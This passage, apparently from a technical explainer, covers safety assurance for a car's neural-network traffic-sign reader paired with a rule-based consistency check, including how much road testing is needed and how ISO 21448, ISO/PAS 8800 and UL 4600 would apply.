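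Testing the estimate on the road would take a long time. Even if no dangerous errors occurred, the carmaker would need about 100,000 independent signs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 30 per million. At 50 signs a day, that is 2,000 days of driving for one car, or 20 days for a fleet of 100 cars on different routes. The third claim needs separate tests, because a correct flag does not help if the cruise control does not respond to it.

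Carmakers could use such an argument under several safety standards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera misreads a muddy sign. Developers following it should reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones. A consistency check can help with both, because it catches some known misreadings and its flags from the road can reveal conditions that nobody had thought to test. However, the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so tests against deliberate attackers mainly support a separate security argument.

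ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI components in road vehicles more directly. It covers their whole life, from safety requirements and training data to testing and monitoring on the road. In the standard's terms, a rule can state a safety requirement for the network's output, and the check can act as a safeguard outside the network. The carmaker still has to show that the training data include the signs and weather the car will meet. The check cannot supply this evidence, because it does not examine the image and can detect a missed sign only if another rule requires a sign to be present.

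UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the whole vehicle is safe, and it leaves the choice of technology to the developer. It also calls for measurements during use that show whether the argument still holds. One such measurement could be the number of flags per thousand signs. A sudden rise might mean that a map update has failed or that the law has changed. A low number could mean either that the network is making few errors or that its errors no longer break the rules, so the carmaker has to keep comparing a random sample of unflagged readings with the real signs.
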